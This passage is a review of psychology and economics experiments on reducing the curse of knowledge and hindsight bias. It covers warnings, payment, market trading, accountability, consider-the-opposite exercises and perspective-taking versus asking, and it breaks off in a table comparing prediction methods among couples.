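# Attempts to correct the curse of knowledge, and what the evidence shows

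## What the bias is, and what happens when people are warned about it

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of informed people to overestimate what less-informed people know, think or can do. It can lead a teacher to skip a step that has long felt obvious, or an engineer to write a manual that only other engineers understand. Hindsight bias is the same error about the past. After people learn an outcome or an answer, they overestimate how well they or anyone else could have predicted it.

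*Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) treats judging somebody less informed and recalling one's own earlier ignorance as the same difficulty, because both require people to set aside what they now know. Bernstein and colleagues (2016) blame this difficulty for ineffective teaching and for writing that readers misunderstand. Debiasing is psychologists' term for any procedure meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment, and much of their work on this error has dealt with hindsight bias. A remedy might help people recover their own earlier view but leave them poor at judging a reader's, so it matters which judgment an experiment measured.

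Many of the experiments use a hypothetical design. The experimenter tells people the answer to a question, asks how they would have responded without it, and compares their replies with those of people who were not told the answer. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, whose work in the 1970s opened the field, asked whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. The correct answer is Chinese. Fischhoff (1976) reported in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* that people who had not been told the answer gave it a mean probability of .134, while those who had been told thought they would have given it .321.

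A bias index, *w*, which goes back to the economists Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, puts such results on one scale:

*w* = (informed estimate − uninformed answer) / (informed answer − uninformed answer)

A *w* of 0 means the informed person estimated the uninformed answer exactly, and a *w* of 1 means he or she assumed that everybody else knows the answer too. For Aladdin, *w* is (.321 − .134) / (1 − .134), or about .22, so knowing the answer moved people's estimates roughly a fifth of the way from the uninformed answer to the assumption that everybody knows.

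### Fischhoff's warning

Fischhoff did this work with funding from the US Department of Defense and had a practical use in mind. An intelligence agency must keep deciding which of its sources are worth having, and an analyst who feels he knew a report's contents all along will undervalue its source. After finding the bias in two experiments, Fischhoff ran a third to see whether telling people about it would remove it. The results appeared the next year in a journal article, *Perceived Informativeness of Facts*.

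Fischhoff recruited 109 paid volunteers through an advertisement in the University of Oregon's student newspaper. They first answered 75 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers, by estimating the probability that one of the answers was correct. They then received 27 new questions with the correct answers circled. Fischhoff asked them to respond as they would have if the answers had not been circled, so he was measuring their judgments about their own knowledge. He gave one group no further advice. He told a second group that the value of the research would depend largely on their effort, and asked them to pay as much attention as they could.

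The third group read a detailed warning. Fischhoff explained that people in earlier studies had exaggerated how much they would have known. He gave the example of a question about the meaning of "adaptive radiation", on which uninformed people had split evenly, while people who knew the answer believed they would have given it a probability of about .60. He asked the volunteers to "do everything you can to avoid this bias" and described one cause of it, that people who know the right answer can hardly imagine believing the wrong one. He told them to make certain that they had not forgotten any reason in favour of the wrong answer, and to consider how that answer might have fitted with the other things they knew. Finally, he cautioned them against overcorrecting, which would lead them to underestimate what they would have known.

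The table gives the mean probabilities each group assigned. Fischhoff did not compute the index *w*, so its values were calculated here from his means, with 1 as the informed answer for a correct alternative and 0 for a wrong one.

| Group | People | Correct answers | *w* | Wrong answers | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the answers | 68 | .526 | 0 | .479 | 0 |
| Saw the answers, no advice | 39 | .622 | .20 | .396 | .17 |
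| Saw the answers, urged to work hard | 34 | .618 | .19 | .407 | .15 |
| Saw the answers, warned of the bias | 36 | .631 | .22 | .403 | .16 |

On correct answers, the warned group did slightly worse than the others, inflating their estimates by .105 after reading about people who had inflated an estimate by .10. On wrong answers the index fell a little, but it fell at least as far among people whom Fischhoff had only urged to work hard, so the content of the warning is unlikely to explain the drop. The pattern across questions also barely changed. For correct answers, the warned group's average estimates correlated at .957 with those of people who had received no advice.

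Fischhoff searched the data afterwards and found one sign that the warning had an effect. On wrong answers, it reduced the bias most for the questions where the bias had been largest, a correlation of .635. This may just be regression to the mean. Estimates for wrong answers were unstable from one experiment to the next, and a question that shows a very large bias once by chance will tend to show a smaller one the next time, with or without a warning.

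Fischhoff let volunteers choose their own sessions, ran the warned group last, and took the uninformed figures from people in his previous experiment. These weaknesses seem unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from the warning. On the 25 questions that the two experiments shared, unwarned groups gave correct answers a mean of .644 in the previous experiment and .637 in the new one. The caution against overcorrecting is a more serious problem because it may have cancelled some of the benefit of the other advice, and the data can't separate the two effects.

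Another possible explanation is that people liked to look knowledgeable. Fischhoff thought this unlikely. He had told the volunteers that he wanted their answers in order to gauge how difficult the questions were, which gave them little reason to boast, and he had openly challenged the warned group to avoid the error.

His explanation was that when people learn an answer, they immediately combine it with what they already know about the topic. They reinterpret older information to fit the answer and strengthen the links between the answer and the reasons that support it. They do this so naturally that they do not notice. On this account, a person who tries to disregard the answer is still reasoning with beliefs that it has changed.

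Fischhoff acknowledged that a failed warning can prove little. A warning works only if the researcher has understood the source of the bias, explained it, and given people something they can use, and a failure does not show which of these was missing. He suspected that people had not been given something they could use, because the right answer is such important information that it is extremely hard to ignore. He also conceded that his advice had addressed only one effect of knowing the answer, which is that people have too few reasons for the alternative.

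Research on a related problem gave some reason for hope. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people false scores for how well they could tell genuine suicide notes from fakes. Even after the experimenters revealed that they had rigged the scores, people went on believing they were as good or bad at the task as the scores had suggested. A longer session, in which the experimenters explained why such impressions persist and how to weaken them, largely removed them, so explaining a bias can work. But those people had to discard false information, whereas people in a hindsight experiment must set aside information they still believe, and which is true.

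### Fuller explanations

Pohl and Hell found that neither a more complete explanation nor practice reduced the bias (*No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing*, 1996), though both should have helped if communication was the weak step. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, a survey of the field, are a little more positive about warnings. They credit them with "only limited success", citing Pohl and Hell among others, and add that some of the early work, by Hasher, Attig and Alba, used only rather artificial trivia questions.

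Half a century after his first experiments, Fischhoff still concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about the bias has "no discernible effect". He is cautiously more hopeful about helping people reconstruct how things looked to them at the time.

A recent experiment on training is consistent with this, although it didn't test a warning. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people in four groups did a task and then recalled how confident they had been beforehand, so the measure was again a judgment about their own past. The confidence they remembered was closer to their actual performance than the confidence they had reported, by about a third of a standard deviation. All four groups made this error, and the training, which aimed to improve people's judgment of their own abilities, did not significantly change its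 size (p = .328).

### Orders to disregard the outcome

Courts usually tell jurors to ignore information rather than teach them psychology. Fischhoff also tried this approach in the 1975 experiments that started the field. He gave people accounts of historical, political and clinical cases together with the outcome, and asked how probable the outcome had been. Blank and colleagues recount that people still gave inflated probabilities when told to ignore the outcome and answer as they would have beforehand, or to answer as others who did not know the outcome would.

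A trial gives people more to think about than a short case history, and perhaps more reason to be careful. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, simulated one for 76 Stanford undergraduates, using half an hour of recorded testimony and slides of the witnesses. In the case, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator to watch it through the winter. An operator costs $100,000 a year and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring one is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeds 10 per cent.

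One group heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before anything had happened, and 6 of the 25 (24 per cent) would have hired the operator. The others heard almost the same evidence as jurors. They were told that the city had not hired the operator, a barge and some ice had lodged under the bridge, the river had flooded, and a bakery was suing. The judge told them to work out the probability from the information available when the city made its decision, "not as of now", but 15 of the 26 (57.7 per cent) still held the city liable. The jurors were judging what somebody else should have foreseen, and the judge's explicit instruction did not eliminate the difference between the two groups.

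A third group received that instruction and also a warning. At the start, the judge asked them to consider how the events leading to the accident could have turned out differently. At the end, he reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might have gone otherwise or never happened. The city's lawyer also asked them to picture a winter without a flood and an operator sitting idle in his booth. Fourteen of these 25 jurors (56.0 per cent) found against the city.

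The difference of less than two percentage points between warned and unwarned jurors is too small to distinguish from zero, but the groups were small enough that chance could have hidden a real drop of 20 points. The experiment rules out a cure but not a modest benefit. Some of the gap between the committee and the juries may also come from the setting, since a trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame. This does not affect the comparison between warned and unwarned jurors, who sat through the same trial.

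Kamin and Rachlinski offer two explanations for the failure. Jurors may have missed the warning among everything else they heard, or they may have heard it but skipped the exercise because nobody checked. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the experiments that had reduced the bias made people state reasons for other outcomes. Earlier attempts merely to alert people to the bias had failed, and for this they cite Fischhoff, Wood (1978), and Kurtz and Garfield (1978).

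Later work on legal judgment is more encouraging. Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń studied how a harmful outcome raises people's estimates of how likely the harm had been and makes them more willing to call somebody negligent. They tested three strategies for reducing the effect. According to the abstract that the ethics centre INCET published, not all of them worked, but "at least some prove promising", and the two researchers recommend those to criminal courts.

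### Instructions to think about the other person

None of this quite matches the position of a writer, who has to estimate what a particular kind of reader knows now. Writers are often told to put themselves in the reader's place. Psychologists call this perspective-taking, which means imagining another person's point of view rather than asking or observing them. Damen, Van der Wijst, Van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2020), in *Can the Curse of Knowing Be Lifted?*, tested whether telling people to do this helps.

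They borrowed a story from the psychologist Boaz Keysar. Tom takes his parents to a restaurant that his colleague June recommended. The next day he writes to her that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The dinner was excellent in one version and poor in the other, but June cannot tell which, so she has no reason to suspect sarcasm in either. Readers know how the dinner went. If they could set that knowledge aside, they would expect June to take the message the same way in both versions.

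The first experiment tested 229 employees of a Dutch banking group rather than the usual students. Half of them first practiced taking June's point of view by reading a description of her and answering four questions as she would, such as whether she would choose a skydiving workshop or a visit to a brewery. Then everyone rated how June would take Tom's messages, from 1 (very sincere) to 7 (very sarcastic). Without the exercise, people rated her impression at 3.06 after a bad experience and 2.17 after a good one, a gap of 0.89. With the exercise, the gap was 1.03, which was wider rather than narrower, but the difference was well within chance.

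The second experiment, with 211 students in the analysis, addressed the objection that June's taste in outings has nothing to do with what she knows about Tom's dinner. Each student read twelve stories in which Tom leaves a friend an ambiguous voicemail. In one, he has been to a dance class that Eileen is thinking of joining. Before rating how Eileen would understand the message, students in one group had to answer what she expected of the class and whether she knew what had happened there. The computer then told them whether they were right, so they all read that Eileen did not know just before they made the judgment.

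Answering questions about Eileen's view made no reliable difference. The gap between the bad and the good experiences was 0.91 for students who had not answered these questions and 1.10 for those who had. It was 1.57 for a third group, who answered questions about Tom's view instead, but the main analysis found no significant difference among the three groups. The bias index can be adapted to these figures by dividing each gap by 3.30, the gap when a separate group rated what Tom himself had meant. This gives a *w* of about .28 without any questions and .33 with the questions about Eileen. Both are somewhat higher than Fischhoff's .20, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to be meaningful.

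The students made some allowance for the listener's ignorance, as the lower ratings show, but not enough. Fischhoff had to leave open whether a failure of communication explained his result. That explanation is no longer very plausible, because Damen and colleagues told people exactly what the other person did not know.

The same thing happens when people speak. In *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, also by Damen and colleagues, a speaker described one of several figures on a table so that a partner could pick it out. Only the speaker could see one of the figures. If that figure was the only large circle, calling the target "the small circle" gave the partner a detail he didn't need and hinted at something he couldn't see. In the second experiment, with 103 pairs in the analysis, some speakers had to show on every turn which three figures their partner could see, and the experimenter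 confirmed their choice. They still mentioned the needless details as often as speakers who were not prompted in this way.

One set of instructions did work. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (2020) used a similar game but tested the listener, who follows the requests of a "director". The director cannot see some of the objects on display, and therefore cannot mean them. Telling listeners to hold back their own point of view had no significant effect on their errors, but explaining how the director's view limits what he can be referring to clearly helped. The paper also describes an earlier study by Apperly and colleagues, in which listeners did much better when told to ignore every slot with a grey background than when asked to take the director's perspective into account.

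These listeners were working out what somebody could see, which is simpler than working out what somebody understands. Still, the contrast fits the failures above. Telling people to suppress their knowledge, or reminding them that another person lacks it, leaves them to work out what they should do differently. The successful instructions told them what to do. This was possible because the experimenter knew exactly which objects the director couldn't see, whereas a person writing for strangers has no such list of what readers don't know. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, a follow-up to the voicemail experiments, Damen and colleagues supplied the missing information more directly, and the bias disappeared once readers saw how the addressee had taken the message.

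## Payment, feedback and trading

*The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested three reasons economists had to doubt that findings like Fischhoff's mattered outside the laboratory. People might be careless when nobody pays them to be accurate. They might learn to correct the error if told how far off they had been. And even if most people stayed biased, a market might correct them, because the less biased traders could have more influence on prices. The paper also introduced the term "curse of knowledge" in print, which the psychologist Robin Hogarth had suggested.

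### The earnings forecasts

Camerer and colleagues first collected uninformed judgments. They gave 51 students at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reports on eight real but not very well-known companies. The investment advisory firm Value Line had written the reports in January 1980. Each one described the company's business and prospects and gave its earnings per share for the previous ten years. The students forecast each company's 1980 earnings and received $1 for every forecast within 10 per cent of the true figure.

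Other students then read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added, and had to estimate the average forecast of the first 51 students. If they were biased, they would fail to ignore the 1980 figure and their estimates would be too close to it.

Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals and energy company, shows how that figure could mislead them. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Value Line's analysts had noted that buying a coal producer had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. Anyone who knows the 1980 result is likely to focus on this remark, since $3.37 plus 30 cents is $3.67, and may suppose that the forecasters did the same sum. But the forecasters didn't know that earnings would rise by 29 cents, so they had no reason to single out the remark. On the same page, the analysts also predicted that sales of chemicals would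 soon fall, and worried that the company could run short of crude oil for its refinery.

The informed students worked under three different arrangements:

| Group | People | Background | Pay for each accurate estimate | Learned the true average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid only | 19 | Chicago MBA students | $1.00 | No |
| Paid, with feedback | 13 | Chicago MBA students | $1.00 | Yes, after each guess |
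| Traders | 18, in two markets of nine | Wharton students who had been in earlier market experiments | $0.25, plus trading profits | Yes, after each company |

Traders started each session with two certificates and a $50 cash loan. Each certificate paid a single dividend equal to the average forecast of the original 51 students, regardless of what the company had actually earned. Traders shouted out the prices at which they would buy or sell. Those who thought the price too high could sell certificates they did not have and pay the dividend themselves, so a few unbiased people could profit from everyone else's mistake. There were two sessions for each company, and the traders wrote down their estimates of the average forecast before, between and after them.

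### What changed the estimates

Students who earned $1 for each accurate estimate still thought the forecasts were closer to the actual earnings than they were. Those who also received feedback did no better overall. In the test results that Camerer and colleagues list for seven companies, the group with feedback did better on four and the group without it did better on three.

The feedback may have been hard to learn from. Actual earnings were higher than the forecasts for some companies and lower for others, so a biased student would have guessed too high for some and too low for others. To see a consistent error, the student would have had to compare each miss with the actual earnings.

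Traders showed about half as much bias as the other students. Camerer and colleagues count the difference as significant for three of the eight companies, although one (t = 1.93) falls just short of significance on the usual two-sided test. For two companies, one of them Diamond Shamrock, the traders were slightly more biased than the other students. Market prices also settled between the forecasts and the actual earnings. Prices were less biased in the second session than in the first in 11 of 13 comparisons.

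Traders were unlikely to go bankrupt in these markets, so the markets can't have worked by driving out the worst traders. Camerer and colleagues suggest that less biased traders acted more often, and that the others learned from what they did. This would require traders to know roughly how biased they were. When asked to predict their rank within the group, traders were fairly accurate, with correlations between .58 and .99, but they had already seen their results.

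The evidence that the less biased traders were more active is weak. They made 55.8 per cent of the bids, offers and acceptances, against 50 for an even split. The excess is statistically significant (z = 3.04), but the test assumes that the actions were independent, even though only 18 people made them all. Traders with more accurate estimates did not reliably earn more. The correlation between accuracy and profit was .39 in one market and −.03 in the other.

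It is uncertain whether trading halved the bias, because the traders differed from the other students in other ways. They came from another university, had more experience of markets and were paid differently. Their final estimate for each company was also their third, while the other students made only one. The difference in university probably matters least, because when Camerer and colleagues asked 31 more Chicago students to estimate the Wharton forecasts without knowing the actual earnings, their estimates showed no bias.

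The traders' own revisions are better evidence. In 131 cases a trader's estimate clearly became more or less biased, and in 83 (63 per cent) it became less biased. Trading probably helped, but no group made repeated estimates without trading, so some of the improvement may have come from people reconsidering their estimates. With 13 people in the feedback group and only eight companies, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from feedback that was modest or took longer to appear.

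Economists do not always regard the bias as harmful. Camerer and colleagues point out that a seller who assumes buyers can see a hidden defect may ask a fairer price. Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi (2026) explore the idea in a mathematical model in *Information Provision and the Curse of Knowledge*, but do not test a remedy. In the model, a founder must decide whether to pay for producing information that an investor could use. If she already knows what the investor wants to find out, the bias makes her disclose less, because she thinks he may know it too. If her knowledge only helps to interpret the information, the bias makes her disclose more, because she overestimates how well he will understand it. This extra disclosure benefits the investor at the founder's expense.

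### Payment against no payment

Camerer and colleagues paid everyone, so they could show that a bias survives payment but not whether payment reduces it. Hell, Gigerenzer, Gauggel and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias: An interaction of automatic and motivational factors?*, had tested whether it does a year earlier, for people's judgments about their own past. At the University of Constance, 59 students answered 88 numerical questions, such as how long a hundred-mark note is. A week later, after seeing the correct answers, they tried to recall their original ones. Each student received 18 marks for taking part. Just before the recall test, the experimenters promised 28 of them another 25 marks if they were among the three most accurate.

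The students with a chance of the prize showed less bias, but the overall difference was not significant. The prize did seem to help in some conditions. Students without it were more biased when they had seen the correct answer just before recalling their own, and the prize removed this extra bias. It made no difference on questions where the students had originally written down a reason for their answer. The students were trying to remember their own answers, and people may try harder to remember when money is at stake. Someone estimating what a stranger knows has no such memory to search, so payment may well help a writer or teacher less.

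### Paying for the answer

People could avoid the bias by leaving such estimates to someone less informed. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, found that many do the opposite. They showed 66 business students at Carnegie Mellon University video clips in which two nearly identical pictures alternated. In one clip, the only difference was that a helicopter's shadow disappeared. For each clip, the students estimated how many of their uninformed classmates would spot the difference, and could earn up to $10 for a close estimate.

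Only 20 per cent of uninformed students spotted the difference. On average, students who had to look for it themselves estimated that 30 per cent would spot it, and those the experimenters told about it estimated 58 per cent. The estimate of 58 per cent gives a bias index of about .48, if 20 per cent is the uninformed answer and 100 per cent the informed one. The prospect of $10 did not prevent this large error.

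Thirteen of the students who had to look for the difference found it. They guessed that 63 per cent of their classmates would find it, so they were at least as biased as the students who had simply been told. Those who failed to find it guessed 22 per cent, which was almost exactly right. Thirteen students is a small sample, but the result suggests that people can start to underestimate how hard a problem is within seconds of solving it.

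For one clip, the students could pay 50 cents to open an envelope that revealed the difference. Nineteen of the 66 did so, and none of them earned anything for their estimates, while those who left the envelope sealed earned an average of $1.49. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the charge itself may have led students to think the information was valuable.

Another of their experiments avoided this problem by making the choice free. People predicted how long others would take to solve a puzzle, and about half of these predictors knew the solution. Another 53 students chose whether their own pay would depend on a predictor who knew the solution or one who didn't, and 33 chose one who did. The informed predictors earned less on average, $1.46 against $1.77 for the uninformed. Neither the preference for informed predictors nor the difference in earnings quite reached statistical significance.

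Feedback had some effect on this kind of choice. Another 59 students chose six times between being paid for an uninformed person's guess about a clip and being paid for an informed person's guess, which cost 10 cents. They always saw how much the guess had earned, and after each of the last four choices the experimenters also told them how many people had spotted the difference. The share choosing an informed guess rose from 22 per cent in the first round to 34 per cent in the fourth, then fell to 19 per cent in the sixth, so much of the fall reversed the earlier rise. These students were learning whose guesses to trust, which is probably easier than learning to guess well when one knows the answer.

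*The Biases of Others*, by Madarász, Danz and Wang, found that people typically expect those with different information to overestimate how much of it is shared. The participants also made this mistake themselves.

Loewenstein and colleagues warn against applying their results to every kind of knowledge. The solution to a puzzle tends to look obvious once people have seen it, whereas people surprised by the answer to a trivia question can realize that few others will know it. But they may still overestimate how many will. In Tullis and Feder (2022), *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, 131 students went through 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they answered a question, learned the correct answer and estimated how many people would know it without having studied it. They overestimated by 9 percentage points in the first round and by 12 in the third. They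 also became slightly worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, as the correlation between their estimates and the true difficulty fell from .55 to .49.

Over the course of the experiment, the students came to rely less on their own ability to answer. When Tullis and Feder reduced this reliance further in another experiment, the estimates still did not become more accurate. They conclude that people lack good clues to what others know. That would explain why payment achieves little, since extra effort can't make up for missing information.

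### Having to justify a judgment

Kennedy's 1993 dissertation, *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, had made a similar argument about accountability, which means having to justify one's judgments to others, as auditors constantly must. Kennedy argued that accountability should correct errors that come from saving effort, such as giving too much weight to the latest piece of evidence, but not the curse of knowledge, because having to justify a judgment does not change what a person knows or remembers.

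Kennedy's results fitted the argument. Accountability stopped MBA students from giving too much weight to the latest evidence, a mistake that professional auditors did not make even without it. It did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either group. Kennedy tested this on two ordinary audit tasks, judging whether a company could stay in business and checking whether the figures in its accounts were plausible. Both tasks required people to disregard information they already had, which is closer to hindsight than to judging what a reader knows.

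Experience may help more than accountability. Reeve, Holmes and colleagues (2001), in *Debiasing the curse of knowledge and audit judgement*, asked auditors at a large accounting firm in Sydney to evaluate a company's internal controls, and found that relevant experience reduced the bias. However, auditors with that experience may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Kennedy's professionals were biased despite their training, so experience of the particular task may matter more than years in the profession.

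In a third experiment, published with the other two in 1995, Kennedy eliminated the bias by having people explain why a particular outcome might not occur. The jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial did not have to give such reasons.

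## Listing other outcomes, and asking experts to think like beginners

Kennedy had people explain why an outcome might not occur. This is a version of consider-the-opposite, a technique that requires people to give reasons why another answer or outcome could have been true. Fischhoff had recommended something similar in the warning but did not require it.

### Reasons for the other outcome

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, applied the technique to a complaint researchers often hear, that a study found only what everybody already knew. Public support for research was falling, and they worried that outsiders would dismiss informative work as predictable. In three experiments, people judged how predictable the results of scientific studies had been. Those who had been told the results tended to think they had known all along what the studies would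 find. They were misjudging their own foresight rather than other people's knowledge.

Slovic and Fischhoff reported that forcing people to consider how the research could have turned out differently reduced the bias. This is a more modest result than Kennedy's.

The bias they found has replicated better than some others. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the first of the three experiments with 608 people and found the bias again, with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. Their study confirmed the bias but did not test the method for correcting it.

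Chen and colleagues replicated one of the experiments in Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975) with 890 people, but a preregistered attempt by Seda and colleagues in 2025 failed. If hindsight bias varies this much between samples, a low level of bias after an exercise is little evidence that the exercise worked, unless the experimenters also tested similar people who did not do it.

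The consider-the-opposite technique has also worked with professionals. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Faust, Guilmette and Hart had neuropsychologists list reasons in favour of different diagnoses. *Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Task Completion Time Estimates* (Thomas, 2004), a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, reports that the exercise made them less overconfident and more accurate. Arkes and colleagues believed that listing the reasons made the clinicians think more deeply about the case. Hindsight bias and overconfidence are different errors, but the first can lead to the second, because a clinician who believes that the last diagnosis was obvious has little reason to doubt the next one.

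Thomas lists similar successes with general-knowledge questions and with predictions about people's careers and future lives. In these studies people had to think of reasons against a judgment they had just made or were about to make, and often write them down. According to Fischhoff, informed people lack reasons for the alternative, and this exercise may supply them.

Asking for more reasons can backfire, however. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) had people list either two or ten ways in which an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found the task hard and showed more hindsight bias. The likely explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how easily it comes to mind. Someone who struggles to think of a fifth way a war could have been lost may decide that it was never going to be lost. Anyone who uses this exercise in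 a review or checklist should therefore ask for only one or two good reasons.

People must also be able to think of things to list. A neuropsychologist can give reasons for a rival diagnosis because she knows which symptoms point to it. But an engineer writing a manual would have to list what confuses a beginner, and may not know.

### Experts predicting beginners

Hinds (1999), in *The curse of expertise*, studied this second kind of judgment. In one study, experts, intermediate users and novices predicted how long novices would take to complete a complex task. In another, Hinds experimentally manipulated people's expertise. In both studies, people with more expertise predicted novices' times less accurately. They were also resistant to techniques meant to stop them from underestimating those times.

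Experts differ from novices in more than what they know. People who become experts may have learned quickly, for example, and may expect everyone else to do the same. The second study created the difference in expertise experimentally, so its results are stronger evidence that expertise itself makes predictions less accurate.

The online-training company OpenSesame gives more details in an article for course designers, though its account is secondhand. According to the article, the task was to use voicemail on a mobile phone, when mobile phones were fairly new. Hinds tried asking experts to think back to when they were learning, and also tried giving them a list of problems that beginners commonly have, but neither helped.

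The first prompt may have failed because experts remember learning as quicker and smoother than it was. The failure of the list is more surprising, because the list may have given experts new information about beginners. But a list of problems does not show how many minutes each one will add. OpenSesame adds that the experts divided the procedure into as many steps as the beginners did but misjudged how hard each step would be. If so, they had not forgotten the steps, and checking a manual for missing steps would not have corrected their estimates.

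Some of the resistance may have had little to do with expertise, because time estimates are generally hard to improve. Thomas found that techniques that work well for other judgments have mostly failed for time estimates. Byram asked people to list things that could go wrong when assembling a piece of furniture, such as a broken part, but they still underestimated how long the job would take them. Dividing the job into three parts and estimating each one did not help either. Newby-Clark and colleagues had people imagine pessimistic scenarios, such as computer failures, for tasks like college assignments. Their estimates were no more accurate, and they thought the scenarios were unlikely. Experts given a list of beginners' problems could likewise accept that each one is possible without expecting it to take much time.

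It is not clear why time should be different. Newby-Clark and colleagues suggested that people have more at stake in their own coursework than in trivia questions. Thomas objects that considering other outcomes also improved people's predictions about their own careers, where they presumably had plenty at stake.

Information about how long tasks really take has sometimes helped. Thomas describes a study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross in which students were less optimistic about an assignment after they had linked it to similar work they had done before. In Thomas's own experiments, people who had already done all or much of a task predicted more accurately how long it would take them. But these people were all estimating their own times, and experience of a task seems to be a poor guide to how long someone else's first attempt will take.

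Hinds raises the possibility that people with an intermediate level of expertise predict novices' performance best. This is plausible because, unlike novices, they know what the task involves, and they may still remember where they got stuck. But the idea may not apply to every kind of knowledge. In the experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, people who had just spotted the difference between two pictures already overestimated how many others would spot it. Such a puzzle may have no intermediate stage, since a person either sees the answer or doesn't, whereas people learn to use a machine gradually. Asking an intermediate user also replaces the expert's judgment instead of improving it.

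### Relying less on one's own knowledge

These failures may occur because informed people rely too heavily on their own experience, assuming that an answer that comes easily to them also comes easily to others. If so, a remedy would only need to make them rely on that experience less. Tullis and Feder tested this in later experiments with the same 40 trivia questions, again asking students how many others would know the answers.

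They first tested how learning the answers affected students' estimates. In their second experiment, 131 students went through the questions three times but saw the correct answers to only half of them. The following figures were calculated for this report from the paper's regression results. When students never saw the answer, their average estimate was within one percentage point of the truth. When they saw it, they overestimated by about 6 points in the first round and 10 in the third.

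Seeing the answers also made students better at telling easy questions from hard ones. In the first round, their estimates correlated with the true difficulty at about .55 for questions whose answers they saw and .44 for the others. Tullis and Feder explain that the answer itself offers clues to difficulty, such as how familiar it is. It may therefore be worth asking an informed person which of two points readers will find harder, even if he overestimates how many will understand each one.

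In the first two experiments, students had to answer each question just before estimating how many others could. This probably drew their attention to their own knowledge, so Tullis and Feder dropped the requirement in the third experiment. Students saw a question, with or without its answer, and made an estimate. Their overestimates no longer grew reliably from round to round. But by the same kind of calculation, students who could see the answer still overestimated by about 10 points in the first round and 12 in the third, slightly more than in the previous experiment.

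Comparing different experiments is risky, as Tullis and Feder acknowledge, so they ran a fourth with 352 students to test the requirement directly. The students first studied 30 of the 40 questions with their answers, each shown once, twice or three times for six seconds. This uneven training was meant to make the students' own knowledge a bad guide to what others knew, because a student might know an obscure fact only from having just seen it three times. One group then answered each question before estimating how many untrained people would know it. The other group made all its estimates before answering any questions.

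Tullis and Feder measured how closely each student's estimates followed the student's own experience with the questions, meaning whether the answer was right and how long it took. They also measured how closely that experience followed the questions' true difficulty. On both measures, a higher number means a closer connection.

| | Answered first | Estimated first |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 179 | 173 |
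| Link between own experience and estimates | .55 | .48 |
| Link between own experience and true difficulty | .34 | .35 |
| Correlation between estimates and true difficulty | .48 | .47 |

Students who made their estimates first relied less on their own experience, but they were no better at telling easy questions from hard ones. Their average overestimate did not differ from the other group's (p = .96). They overestimated a little less on questions they had studied two or three times, but gave higher estimates for questions they had not studied.

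Tullis and Feder therefore attribute errors in judging what others know to a lack of good clues rather than to too much reliance on one's own experience. When people set that experience aside, they guess instead.

The experiment does not fully establish this. The change in procedure reduced students' reliance on their own experience only from .55 to .48, still well above the .35 that their experience was worth as a clue. A procedure that cut this reliance further might have improved their estimates. Still, Tullis and Feder's explanation fits the other evidence better than simple over-reliance does. It explains why consider-the-opposite works for a diagnosis and why reflection did so little for Hinds's experts. The clinician already has the reasons for another diagnosis in memory, and the exercise brings them out. But an expert may never have known how long a beginner will spend looking for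 the right menu, and thinking harder will not supply that knowledge.

Mental remedies may work even less well outside the laboratory. Tullis and Feder's students could easily remember that they had learned an answer a few minutes earlier, and could make some allowance for it. Someone with twenty years in a field would first have to work out which parts of their knowledge are unusual. Tullis and Feder expect that even their students would have been more biased if they had made their estimates later, after forgetting where they had learned the answers.

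They also cite older experiments by Jameson and colleagues and by Vesonder and Voss. People who received useful information about a particular person's experience with the material became significantly more accurate at predicting what that person knew.

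## Evidence from real readers and students

The most direct way to find out what somebody thinks is to ask. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, compared asking with perspective-taking in the last of 25 experiments. In the earlier ones, they told some people to imagine themselves in another person's position, then tested how well they could read emotions from faces, catch lies or predict what a spouse would enjoy. The instruction did not reliably make people more accurate, and if anything it made them less accurate. Yet when Eyal and colleagues described one of eight such tests to each of 336 people, about 68 per cent predicted that the instruction would help.

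The final experiment tested 104 couples. One partner predicted how far the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion, on a seven-point scale, and so had to judge another person's present views rather than their own past. Some predictors could use any method they liked. Others spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest spent that time asking their partner about either all the statements or only the even- or odd-numbered ones. The partners discussed their opinions without giving ratings, so the predictors still had to convert the answers into numbers.

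| Method | Average error, in scale points | Exact predictions out of 20 | Exact predictions people thought they had made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even-numbered half | 1.15 | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered half | 1.21 | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about everything | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

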